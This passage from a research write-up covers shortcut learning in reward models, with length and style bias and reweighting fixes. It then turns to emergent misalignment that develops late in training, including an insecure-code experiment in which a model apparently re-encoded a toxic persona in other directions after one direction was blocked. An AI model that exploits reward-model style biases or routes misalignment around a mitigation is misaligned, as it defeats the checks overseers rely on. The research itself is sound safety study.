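The training data for reward models can again be split into majority and minority groups. A reward model learns to score responses from pairs in which someone preferred one response to the other, and length is a common shortcut. In the preference data used by *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the preferred response was longer in 58% of pairs, which form the majority group. Under the strength condition, with an α of 0.58, a model would learn length first only if length were more than six times as strong as quality.

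Reward models can nevertheless come to rely heavily on style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on pairs that varied in length and formatting. Accuracy was 87.6% when the better response also had the favoured style, 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% when the worse response had the favoured style. They then reweighted the training pairs by each pair's estimated effect on this bias, which raised accuracy in the third case to 56.6%. The weights correlated only weakly with the difference in length (−0.23), and reweighting by length alone worked far worse, so the pairs that most affect the bias are not simply those in which the shorter response won.

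These accuracies come from the end of training, so they measure how much the model relied on style but not when it began to. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a theoretical analysis with a similar limitation. The analysis covers direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It traces reliance on a spurious feature to the average bias in the data and the feature's correlation with the core feature, neither of which concerns learning order.

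Some evidence suggests that misalignment can also develop late. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, it increased as training progressed. Their experiments with mixed data suggest that a persona can be detected in a model's internal features before it appears in the model's answers. The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

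The clearest example of a shortcut learned late is Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, which used gradient projection with a labelled direction. After one epoch, the model had made 72% of the task improvement that ordinary fine-tuning produced, and only 0.6% of its answers were misaligned. After two epochs, its task score nearly matched that of ordinary fine-tuning, but misalignment had risen to 3.3%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model had learned to encode the persona in other directions. Blocking one direction may therefore only have delayed the shortcut, and a check after the first epoch would have missed most of the later misalignment.
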